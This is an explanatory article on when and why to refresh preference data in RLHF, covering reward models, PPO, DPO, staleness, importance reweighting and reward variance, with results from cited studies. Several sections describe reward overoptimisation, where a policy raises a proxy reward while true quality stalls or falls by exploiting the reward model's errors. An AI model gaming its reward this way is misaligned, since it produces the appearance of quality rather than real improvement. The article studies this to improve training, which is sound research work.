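# Refreshing preference data as a model improves in reinforcement learning from human feedback

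## How preference pairs become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, as with summaries or advice. It relies on people finding it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The judges are often human contractors and sometimes other language models, and they usually compare responses from an earlier version of the model being trained. As the model improves, it eventually stops writing the kind of response the judges saw. Refreshing the preference data means collecting new comparisons on what the model writes now. Whether that is worth the cost depends on how training uses the comparisons.

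In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the pipeline that has since become standard. They started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, and fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with suitable answers. Contractors then ranked several model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second model on these rankings to predict which response a contractor would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

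### From comparisons to scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and two samples from it will usually differ. Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule for choosing an action in a given situation a policy. Here the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action, so "the policy" means the language model being trained. A candidate is a response generated for comparison with another response to the same prompt. A preference pair is two candidates with a label for the better one.

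Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many models. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred its answer. The label records only this preference, not how much better the preferred answer is or whether it is good. Lambert, in a book also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that a pair can still be useful even if every candidate answer to the prompt is wrong.

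Labels are also noisy. The contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The usual way to handle this is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the probability of winning a comparison. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the chance that a judge prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

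P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A has a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference, called the margin, is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so judges should pick A roughly four times in five. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 5 gives 99.3%. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would predict the same choices as 2.0 and 0.5, so comparisons can't reveal absolute quality. The formula also assumes a single scale of quality for all judges, and Liu and colleagues discuss how badly this assumption can fit a group of annotators with different values and expertise.

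Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It is typically a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)),

which is small when the reward model has already put the winner well ahead. In the example above the loss is 0.20 if the judge chose A and 1.70 if the judge chose B. The pull that a pair exerts on the margin equals the probability that the reward model had given to the wrong outcome: 0.18 if A won, 0.82 if B won. At a margin of 5 in the right direction the pull is below 0.01. A pair that the reward model already orders with confidence therefore teaches it almost nothing.

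Ranking several responses makes labelling cheaper than comparing them one pair at a time. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a batch. A dataset can therefore hold less separate evidence than its number of pairs suggests.

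The loss only constrains the scores of responses that appear in a preference pair. The reward model has to generalise to all other text, and nothing in its training checks whether it does so correctly.

### From scores to a better policy

With a reward model in hand, the developers train the policy to produce responses with high scores. They do not let it pursue the score alone. The standard objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing their alternative, is to maximise the average of

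r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

over responses y that the policy writes. Here π(y) is the probability of the response under the current policy and π₀(y) its probability under the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. With β at 0.1, a response that has become e^10 times as probable as it was (about 22,000 times) loses one point of reward, so the reward model has to rate it that much higher to compensate.

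Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason matters more here because it implies that the reward model is accurate only on a limited range of responses. A strong penalty keeps the policy inside that range but limits how much the policy can improve.

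Developers have most often optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes the responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable, while limiting how much the policy changes in each update. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. This stage needs prompts but no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts.

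In PPO, old preference pairs affect the policy only through the reward model. The policy learns only from responses it generated recently, but the reward model that scores them may not have been trained on anything similar.

### Training on the pairs themselves

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective above is

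π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss produces a loss for the policy itself:

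−log sigmoid(β · log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β · log(π(loser)/π₀(loser))).

The policy now also serves as its own reward model, with β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as an implicit score. At the start π equals π₀, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same loss, 0.69. Training then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.5 requires that ratio to grow by a factor of e^15, or about 3.3 million, but the change per word is much smaller because it is spread over all the words of both texts. As the margin grows, the pair has less effect on training, as with a reward model.

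DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because, in its basic form, the policy generates nothing during training. For the same reason, it depends more directly on old pairs, which supply both the judgement and the text. Each step changes the probability of two particular responses that some model wrote earlier, and it affects what the policy would write today only through generalisation, which can go wrong. Lambert describes cases in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected response's more, so that texts nobody compared become more likely. Lambert also reports that many researchers blame DPO's dependence on completions from previous or other models for what they see as its lower performance ceiling compared with online reinforcement learning.

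In the original method, the starting model generates the candidate responses, so the pairs match the policy at least when training begins. Rafailov and colleagues expected many users to use public datasets instead. If the model that generated a dataset's responses is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning on the preferred responses so that the starting model resembles it.

### On-policy, off-policy and the refresh round

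Reinforcement learning distinguishes on-policy algorithms, which train only on recently generated behaviour, from off-policy algorithms, which can also reuse stored behaviour from earlier policies (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). On-policy training is usually more stable, but off-policy training gets more out of each sample.

A preference pair is on-policy if its candidate responses came from the current policy or a very recent version of it, and off-policy if they came from an older or different model. The terms can cause confusion about PPO, which is an on-policy algorithm but often uses a reward model trained only on off-policy pairs.

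Practitioners also use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert notes that with preference data the term tends to mean only that the candidates come from the same family of models. For Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, it meant that the model being fine-tuned had written some of the candidates and many other models had written the rest. So when a developer reports that on-policy data helped, it is worth checking how recent the policy was and what share of the candidates it wrote.

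Staleness is the loss of usefulness in preference pairs, or in a reward model trained on them, caused by changes in the policy since the candidates were generated. The direct response is a refresh round, which means generating candidates from the current policy, labelling them, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. In the version described in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the researchers collect 400 batches of comparisons on the starting policy's responses and train a reward model and a new policy. They then collect another 400 batches on the new policy's responses, reset both models to their initial parameters and retrain them on all 800 batches. They repeat this process until the labelling budget runs out. According to the paper, shorter periods between retraining give better results, but each period requires another full training run. *Statistical Foundations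 of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a theoretical online procedure with only one prompt per round. The current policy answers the prompt twice, the new pair is added to the dataset, and both the reward and the policy are updated before the next prompt.

DPO needs a separate step to obtain fresh responses, because it does not generate any during training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an iterative form in which the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and ordinary DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The responses are new, but the reward model that labels them was still trained on the original pairs.

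*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which teams keep updating preference data and reward models. Early practice was more limited. Ouyang and colleagues noted that one could repeat the comparison and training steps indefinitely, but most of their own comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from policies trained with PPO.

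### The argument for refreshing

The case for paying for new comparisons can be put as four premises.

1. **Training moves the policy's responses away from those that were compared.** This is close to certain, because a policy that kept writing the same responses could not improve. The KL penalty limits the distance without removing it. What is open is how far a given amount of training carries the policy, and whether the distance matters.

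2. **The signal learned from the old pairs is wrong or flat where the policy now is.** It is wrong if poor responses get high scores, so that further training raises the score while quality stalls or falls (overoptimisation). It is flat if responses of different quality get nearly the same score. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the problem as a mismatch between the responses on which the reward model trained and those it must now score. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeated rounds on a chat model in production, offers a suggestive figure: reward models from one stage picked the preferred response in only about 55–60% of later pairs from static chats, and 50–55% from interactive ones, where guessing would achieve 50%. But later batches may also differ in their prompts and annotators,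 so the change in policy need not explain all of that weakness.

3. **New pairs from the policy's current best responses restore the signal.** Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented", though reports on early versions of Claude and on Llama 2 describe several rounds of training as useful. A model that has been through several rounds has also had more data and more training, which makes it hard to credit the freshness of the pairs. Sampling has a limit of its own, which *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) stresses: if the policy gives the best response a tiny probability, that response may never turn up among the candidates. And new labels are expensive enough that Ackermann and colleagues prefer to reweight the old pairs.

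4. **Only data kept out of training can show that they did.** A rising reward score is no proof, since the policy was trained to raise it. Retraining the reward model does not settle the matter either, because the judge and the policy then shape each other, a feedback loop that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts among the costs of refining a reward repeatedly. Ouyang and colleagues drew their test prompts from customers who were absent from the training data, and they asked labellers which responses were better.

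## Why a reward model misjudges a policy that has moved on

It is hard to measure directly whether a reward model goes wrong as the policy moves away from the compared responses, because someone would have to judge the policy's output at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second, proxy reward model on preference pairs labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxy and recorded both scores as the KL divergence from the starting policy grew. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

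For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reused:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d).

Here R is the gain over the starting policy, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and of its training set. At first the gain grows roughly in proportion to d. It peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where log d = a/b. If the formula holds that far out, the policy has lost its entire gain when its KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times the value at the peak. For instance, if a/b is 3, the gain peaks at 55 nats and returns to zero at 403.

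In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Gao and colleagues reported that a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger policies gained less from training, yet their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller ones. This suggests that how far a policy can safely move depends mainly on the reward model. It is less clear how this distance grows with the number of preference pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

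These experiments are four years old, and all of them used a model in place of human raters. But the 2024 paper on direct alignment algorithms, such as DPO, found that the same formula described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's responses, with half the error of a quadratic curve. So the problem persists without a separate reward model. These curves don't show why quality falls, though. The proxy might fail because its training responses are out of date, or because enough optimisation would find the errors in any imperfect reward model.

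### A good fit in the wrong place

Ackermann and colleagues argue for the first explanation, and their argument does not depend on a shortage of data. As a simplified example, suppose that readers like summaries more as they get longer, up to 100 words, and less beyond that. Suppose also that the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word, so it cannot represent the turning point. The first policy writes summaries of 40 to 80 words. Longer is better within that range, so the best-fitting reward model adds to the score for each word, and a million more pairs of the same kind would only confirm that fit. Training then lengthens the summaries. Once they reach 120 to 160 words, the best-fitting reward model would subtract from the score for each word, but the old one still adds to it.

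Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. Misspecification means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the rule exactly. Let L₁(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs from the first policy, and Lᵢ(θ) its average loss on pairs from the policy at a later stage i. With unlimited old pairs, training finds the parameters θ° that minimise L₁. To improve the later policy, developers need the parameters θ* that minimise Lᵢ. Since θ* is the minimum by definition,

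Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*),

and in general the two sides are equal only while the policy has not yet changed. After that, the policy updates follow a reward that is not the best available one for the responses being scored. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that even unlimited preference pairs and unlimited reinforcement learning may fail to produce the best policy.

The inequality does not determine the size of the gap, which could be tiny. The gap also depends on misspecification. A reward model that could represent human judgement exactly would minimise both losses with the same parameters, because a language model gives every possible response some probability, so unlimited old data would eventually cover everything. A reward model with billions of parameters may not be too simple in the sense of the example, but real data are finite, and a flexible model can be just as wrong about kinds of responses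 it has rarely seen. More old pairs would help, but slowly, because the first policy seldom writes such responses.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) traces another kind of misspecification, which a larger network would not remove, to giving each response a single score. It proves that whenever the Bradley–Terry formula cannot reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which policy generated the responses, even with infinite data. In one example of such preferences, three annotators each rank three responses consistently, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

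Suppose the old policy writes B almost every time. Nearly all informative comparisons then involve B, and the fitted reward model scores A 0.69 above B and C 0.69 below B. It therefore predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but two out of three annotators prefer C. Training moves the policy to A. Fresh pairs now mostly involve A, and a reward model fitted to them scores C highest. If the policy moves to C, the next reward model scores B highest. Refreshing the data corrects the error in each round, but the policy keeps cycling through A, C and B.

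Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would choose. If the model could represent preferences perfectly and had enough data, its predictions would not depend on which policy wrote the training responses. They acknowledge that with an approximate model and limited data, accuracy still depends on how many training comparisons involve similar responses. A preference model can therefore also become less accurate as the policy changes.

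### Reweighting old pairs as a test

If the trouble is that the reward model fits the wrong responses, it should be possible to repair it without new labels, by making old pairs count as though the current policy had produced them. Ackermann and colleagues multiply each old pair's loss by an importance weight,

w = πᵢ(winner) · πᵢ(loser) / (π₁(winner) · π₁(loser)),

where πᵢ is the current policy and π₁ the one that wrote the pair. A pair that has become ten times as probable counts ten times as much. On average the weighted loss equals the loss on the current policy's own pairs, so with enough data the minimum is at θ*. The method needs the old policy's probabilities, which rules out many public datasets, and it assumes that judges would give the same verdict on two texts whoever wrote them.

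The first test used a toy problem with actions on a two-dimensional plane and a reward model with only four hidden units, too few to represent the true reward. With a fixed reward model, PPO first improved the true reward and then made it worse. Retraining the reward model with full weights after every 200,000 samples restored its accuracy around the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. The result is good evidence that the mechanism exists, although the toy problem was designed to have this flaw.

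The weights are much harder to use for language, because they compound over tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Suppose that a response has 200 tokens and that the current policy gives each of them a log-probability 0.05 higher, on average, than the old policy did, a change of about 5% per token. Over the whole response the log-ratio is 10, and the weight is e^10, about 22,000. If the other response in the pair has changed as much, the pair's weight is e^20, about 485 million. Most old responses will have become less probable instead, so a handful of pairs dominates the loss and the rest barely affect it, and this imbalance grows as the policy moves further. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Its sampling term shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so if the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping that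 term constant takes a hundred times as many pairs.

To keep the weights manageable, the researchers capped the ratio at ten and then raised it to the power 0.001. The power alone would turn a ratio of 22,000 into 1.01, and with the cap, the largest possible weight is about 1.002. All pairs therefore counted almost equally in the language experiments.

Even so, the results were good. The first policy generated about 278,000 pairs, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the gold labels. The researchers retrained the smaller reward model after every 100,000 training samples. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold reward model scored the policy's response higher than the dataset's reference response.

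| Task and policy | Standard training | With correction, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three training runs, and the other rows come from one run each. Standard training means PPO, except for the 6.9B model, which uses GRPO, a variant that compares several responses to the same prompt. When GPT-4.1 nano took over both labelling and evaluation, the win rate of a 1B policy rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The correction added about a fifth to the training time.

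These figures are weaker evidence for the diagnosis than they look, because the method also changes the KL penalty. After each stage it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In single runs on the summarisation task, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, and moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain therefore came without changing the reward model. The 1.1-point difference between moving the reference point alone and the full method with two stages is well within the noise, since repeated runs of the latter had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The ablation table has no run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, which is the comparison one would want. The strength of the weights also made no consistent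 difference, as exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4% in no clear order.

The 67.5% is hard to reconcile with the strong form of premise 2, because it means the original reward model could still guide the policy well beyond the point at which ordinary PPO stopped improving. At least in this set-up, a policy may be able to move further than the usual penalty implies before an old reward model becomes harmful. Retraining the reward model more often did not help. With each new reward model, the researchers also reset PPO's value function, the network that estimates what score to expect, and it took a while to become accurate again. They suspect this is why longer stages worked better.

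### Older judges and newer responses

A cleaner test of premise 2 would exclude the policy's search for high scores and use labels that are certainly right. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. The judges were language models fine-tuned to pick the better of two responses to a question. The questions came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine models each answered every question 20 times. Four older or weaker models were right 17–26% of the time, and five newer or larger ones were right 42–50% of the time. Each pair the judges compared consisted of a correct and an incorrect response from the same model.

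The researchers trained three base models as judges, using three methods for each, once on responses from older, weaker models and once on responses from newer, stronger ones. All nine judges trained on older responses did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. On the newer responses, the judges trained on newer responses beat their counterparts trained on older ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the whole drop probably isn't due to a better model's mistakes being harder to spot. The gains were 2 points or less with plain supervised fine-tuning and at least 4 points with methods that used DPO.

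The drop was smaller when judges trained on newer responses were tested on older ones. They scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above judges trained on older responses. Retraining from scratch was not always necessary. With DPO, judges trained only on newer responses had beaten the old judges by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points for the three base models. Further training the old judges on newer responses reduced these gaps to 3.3, about zero and 0.7. New questions mattered as much as new responses, with accuracy up to 10.2 points lower on questions that had not appeared in training. A developer who sees a reward model fail on recent data should therefore check whether the prompts have changed before attributing the failure to the policy.

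This is the best direct evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on the age of its training responses, though the effect is moderate. It is uncertain how well this result carries over to RLHF. The labels mark answers as right or wrong instead of recording human preferences, and the newer responses come from different models, which may differ more than two successive versions of one policy do. On the other hand, nobody trained a policy against these judges. In reinforcement learning, a policy moves towards whatever its reward model overrates, so a loss of a few points in average accuracy could do more harm there than in a static test.

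Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, followed a single policy through training. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference between the reward model's scores. The differences shrank as PPO progressed, and by the end most were near zero. The researchers conclude that the reward model had lost its ability to distinguish between the new responses. They may be right, but they had no independent labels for these pairs. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's responses more alike, and a reward model should score two equally good responses about the same.

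MetaRM, a proposed remedy, needs no new labels. Before each update, it shifts the reward model's parameters in the direction that spreads out the scores of the current policy's responses. It then computes the ordinary loss on the old preference pairs at the shifted parameters and uses that gradient for the update. In effect, old pairs count for more when learning from them also helps to separate new responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy's win rate against the supervised model on helpfulness prompts was 39%, 62%, 73% and 67% after the first to fourth rounds. With human evaluators, it was 44%, 65%, 69% and 65%. The improvement is large, but each figure is based on about 100 prompts, and the policy had also received more training by the later rounds. Spreading the scores cannot by itself ensure that the better response gets the higher score, because the only information about which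 response is better comes from the old labels, which were given to other responses.

### Telling staleness from its neighbours

Overoptimisation and staleness often occur together, and Ackermann and colleagues treat the first as a consequence of the second. But even a reward model newly trained on the current policy's responses has errors, which the policy can soon start to exploit. Staleness is also a poor explanation for overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, where a fixed policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found a relationship between proxy and gold scores under this method similar to that under reinforcement learning. The selected responses are unusual even though they all come from the original policy. With n at 1,000, their distribution lies about 5.9 nats from the policy's own. A fresh batch of ordinary pairs from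 the same policy would contain few such responses, so labelling the high-scoring ones would be more useful.

Labelling error can look like staleness because both make a reward model disagree with new labels. Suppose that annotators err independently and equally often, and that two of them agree on 73% of pairs, as in the work of Ouyang and colleagues. A perfect reward model would then match 84% of the labels. If the policy improves and writes pairs of good answers that are hard to tell apart, agreement might fall to 55%, and the same reward model would match only 66%. Its measured accuracy would drop by 18 points even though it had not become any worse. To distinguish labelling error from staleness, developers can have several people label the same new pairs and compare the reward model's accuracy with the ceiling that their agreement implies.

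What people want may also change, perhaps because the product has gained different users or the developer has rewritten its guidelines. Developers can check for this by showing a sample of the old pairs to current annotators. If the annotators reverse many of the old labels, the standard has changed. If they confirm the labels and the reward model fails only on recent responses, staleness is the better explanation. The check can mislead when the policy has caused the change in taste. For example, a warm opening sentence may please annotators while it is rare and irritate them once every response begins that way. They would then reverse the old labels, although neither the users nor the guidelines have changed. Reweighting the old pairs would fail here, because it assumes that annotators' preference between two given texts stays the same.

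Asynchronous training also has a problem with stale data. To keep expensive hardware busy, developers have some machines generate responses with a copy of the policy that is a few updates old while others update the policy. Even if the reward model scores these responses perfectly, the update goes wrong because it treats them as if the current policy had written them. The usual correction is a probability ratio inside the policy update, and new human labels would not fix the error. Ackermann and colleagues note that their own weights are applied in training the reward model instead.

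In DPO, a preference pair can be stale even if everyone still agrees with its label, because the policy would no longer write either response. Weighted preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, reduces the influence of such pairs by multiplying each pair's loss by the current policy's probability of both responses. In a three-run summarisation comparison by Ackermann and colleagues, it raised DPO's win rate from 43.7% to 47.0%. However, they show that the weights are strictly correct only if the original policy gave all responses equal probability.

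## Which pairs still teach a stronger model

Preference pairs can also lose their value while every label stays correct. Suppose that developers collected their comparisons when the policy still made arithmetic mistakes, so most labels record a correct answer beating an incorrect one. The reward model learned that preference long ago, and the current policy gets the arithmetic right every time. Its better answers now differ from its worse ones in some other way, perhaps in how clearly they explain a step, and few of the old pairs differed in that way. More labels of the old kind would teach the reward model almost nothing.

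### What one label adds

As explained earlier, a pair pulls less on its margin m as the reward model grows surer of the winner. Differentiating the loss, −log sigmoid(m) or log(1 + e^(−m)), gives the exact size of the pull:

−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = −(1 − sigmoid(m)).

A preference pair with margin m pushes the model towards a larger margin with a strength of 1 − sigmoid(m). This strength is 0.378 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so one pair at 0.5 pushes as hard as about 21 pairs at 4.

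However, training changes a margin only through the model's parameters, and the effect depends on how the two responses differ. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the gradient for the parameters as 1 − p times the gradient of the margin m, where p = sigmoid(m). In the simplest case, a reward model has one weight θ and one feature x, such as the number of claims that a response supports with evidence. The score is θx and the margin is θΔx, where Δx is the difference in x between the two responses. The gradient for θ then has size (1 − p)Δx.

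Before the judge has chosen, nobody knows which response will win, so what matters is the average over both outcomes. If the reward model's probabilities are right, response A wins with probability p and produces a squared gradient of (1 − p)²Δx². B wins with probability 1 − p and produces p²Δx². The average is

p(1 − p)² Δx² + (1 − p)p² Δx² = p(1 − p) · Δx².

This quantity is the Fisher information, and the more of it the labels supply, the more precisely they determine θ. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the two outcomes are equally likely, and falls to 0.235 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.018 at a margin of 4.

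A pair that the reward model cannot separate is not always worth sending to judges, because the two responses may be identical. Their margin is then zero and p is exactly one half, so the label is as uncertain as it can be. But Δx is zero for every possible feature, so the reward model learns nothing from the label. DPO also learns nothing, because identical texts have identical probabilities whatever the parameters are. Wu and colleagues found such pairs in Light-R1, a public preference dataset of mathematical solutions. After they removed repeated questions and pairs whose two final answers matched, 1,659 of the 3,000 pairs remained.

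The closest pairs are not always the best, even when their responses differ. With only one feature, a fairly easy pair teaches more than a close one. If θ is 1, the margin m equals Δx and the information is m²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. The information is 0.06 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.28 at a margin of 4. It peaks at 0.44 when the margin is about 2.4 and the better response should win 92% of the time.

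Pairs with close scores become more valuable when quality depends on many features. For example, one answer may contain fewer errors while another is much easier to follow. Their scores can be almost equal, and the label shows how people weigh accuracy against clarity. Two rewordings of one answer also score about the same, but a label on them is nearly worthless. It is therefore worth looking for pairs whose responses are similar in overall quality but have different strengths.

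The formula also shows how old pairs can become less useful even when their labels are correct. If the two responses in each old pair hardly differed in the features that now distinguish the policy's responses, Δx was close to zero for those features. Even a very large number of such pairs would leave the corresponding weights uncertain.

### When every response scores alike

A reward model with this gap gives the policy little training signal. If it scores all the policy's responses to a prompt the same, none scores better than expected, so PPO reinforces none of them and only the KL penalty still affects the policy.

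*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reward variance to measure how much a reward model's scores vary across the responses a policy samples for a prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared margin between two such responses. The paper proves that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, this minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

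A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the responses the policy typically writes, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. It might score those responses at 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702, with large differences only between texts that the policy almost never writes. Multiplying all scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold without adding information, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

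The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which real training does not have, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For some share of the prompts, they replaced the dataset's responses with responses from the policy they were about to train, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model served as the gold reward model and labelled all the pairs.

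| Prompts with on-policy pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

On-policy pairs doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's own responses by seven points. A developer who chose by the last column would have picked the reward model that did worst on both measures. Razin and colleagues therefore want accuracy measured on on-policy responses to the training prompts, because reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to those responses. In their experiments, the policy learned poorly from reward models that were accurate only on UltraFeedback's responses, and these models tended to cause overoptimisation. The table also shows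 a reason to keep some old pairs, since keeping a quarter of them barely reduced accuracy on the policy's responses and raised it by ten points on other responses.

To separate accuracy from variance, the researchers also compressed the gold model's scores, keeping their order but cutting the variance to 0.111. This perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models outperformed the original gold model, whose variance was only 0.256. With longer training, the true reward under the trained models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. So a reward model's variance mainly affects how fast the policy improves, while its accuracy mainly affects how much the policy can eventually improve.

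After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures are weak evidence because they come from a handful of reward models, one of which was deliberately built to have low variance. High variance alone is not enough to raise true reward. Among four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and true reward did not rise with them.

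Another theorem is that the best reward model for one starting policy can be a poor one for another, because the two policies write different responses. The proof compares starting policies, but a policy halfway through training is also the starting policy for the rest of training. A reward model that worked well early in training can therefore end up giving the policy's responses nearly equal scores, even though the reward model hasn't changed. The theorems cover reinforcement learning but not best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters.

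Flat scores are sometimes correct. If the policy's responses to a prompt are equally good, new labels won't help, and the developers need a different prompt.

### Locating the capability frontier

The prompts and responses worth labelling are those at the policy's capability frontier: the upper end of what it can produce on a prompt, where its samples still differ in quality. To put a number on this, describe each response by its quantile among the policy's own responses to the same prompt, so that 0.9 means better than 90% of them. If there are no ties, a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All of N independent responses fall below u with probability u^N, and the average quantile of the best one is

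∫₀¹ u · N u^(N−1) du = N / (N + 1).

The best of N responses lies on average at the N/(N + 1) quantile, which is the 80th percentile for 4 responses, about the 94th for 16 and the 99th for 99. Reaching higher percentiles takes many more samples. With 16, there is only a 56% chance that at least one is in the top 5%. The best response must also be identified, and if the reward model does this, N/(N + 1) is a quantile of its scores, which need not match quality.

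A prompt is useful only while the policy's samples for it still differ. If the policy solves a task with right and wrong answers 95% of the time, all 16 samples will be correct in 44% of cases, leaving no incorrect response to compare with a correct one. This almost never happens if the policy solves the task half the time. Developers therefore have to replace prompts as well as responses as the policy improves.

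Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason for concentrating on the upper end. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. If the reward r is the quantile just described and β is 0.1, the best tenth of responses goes from 10% of the probability to 63%, and the bottom half falls from 50% to 0.7%. The KL divergence from the starting policy is only 1.3 nats.

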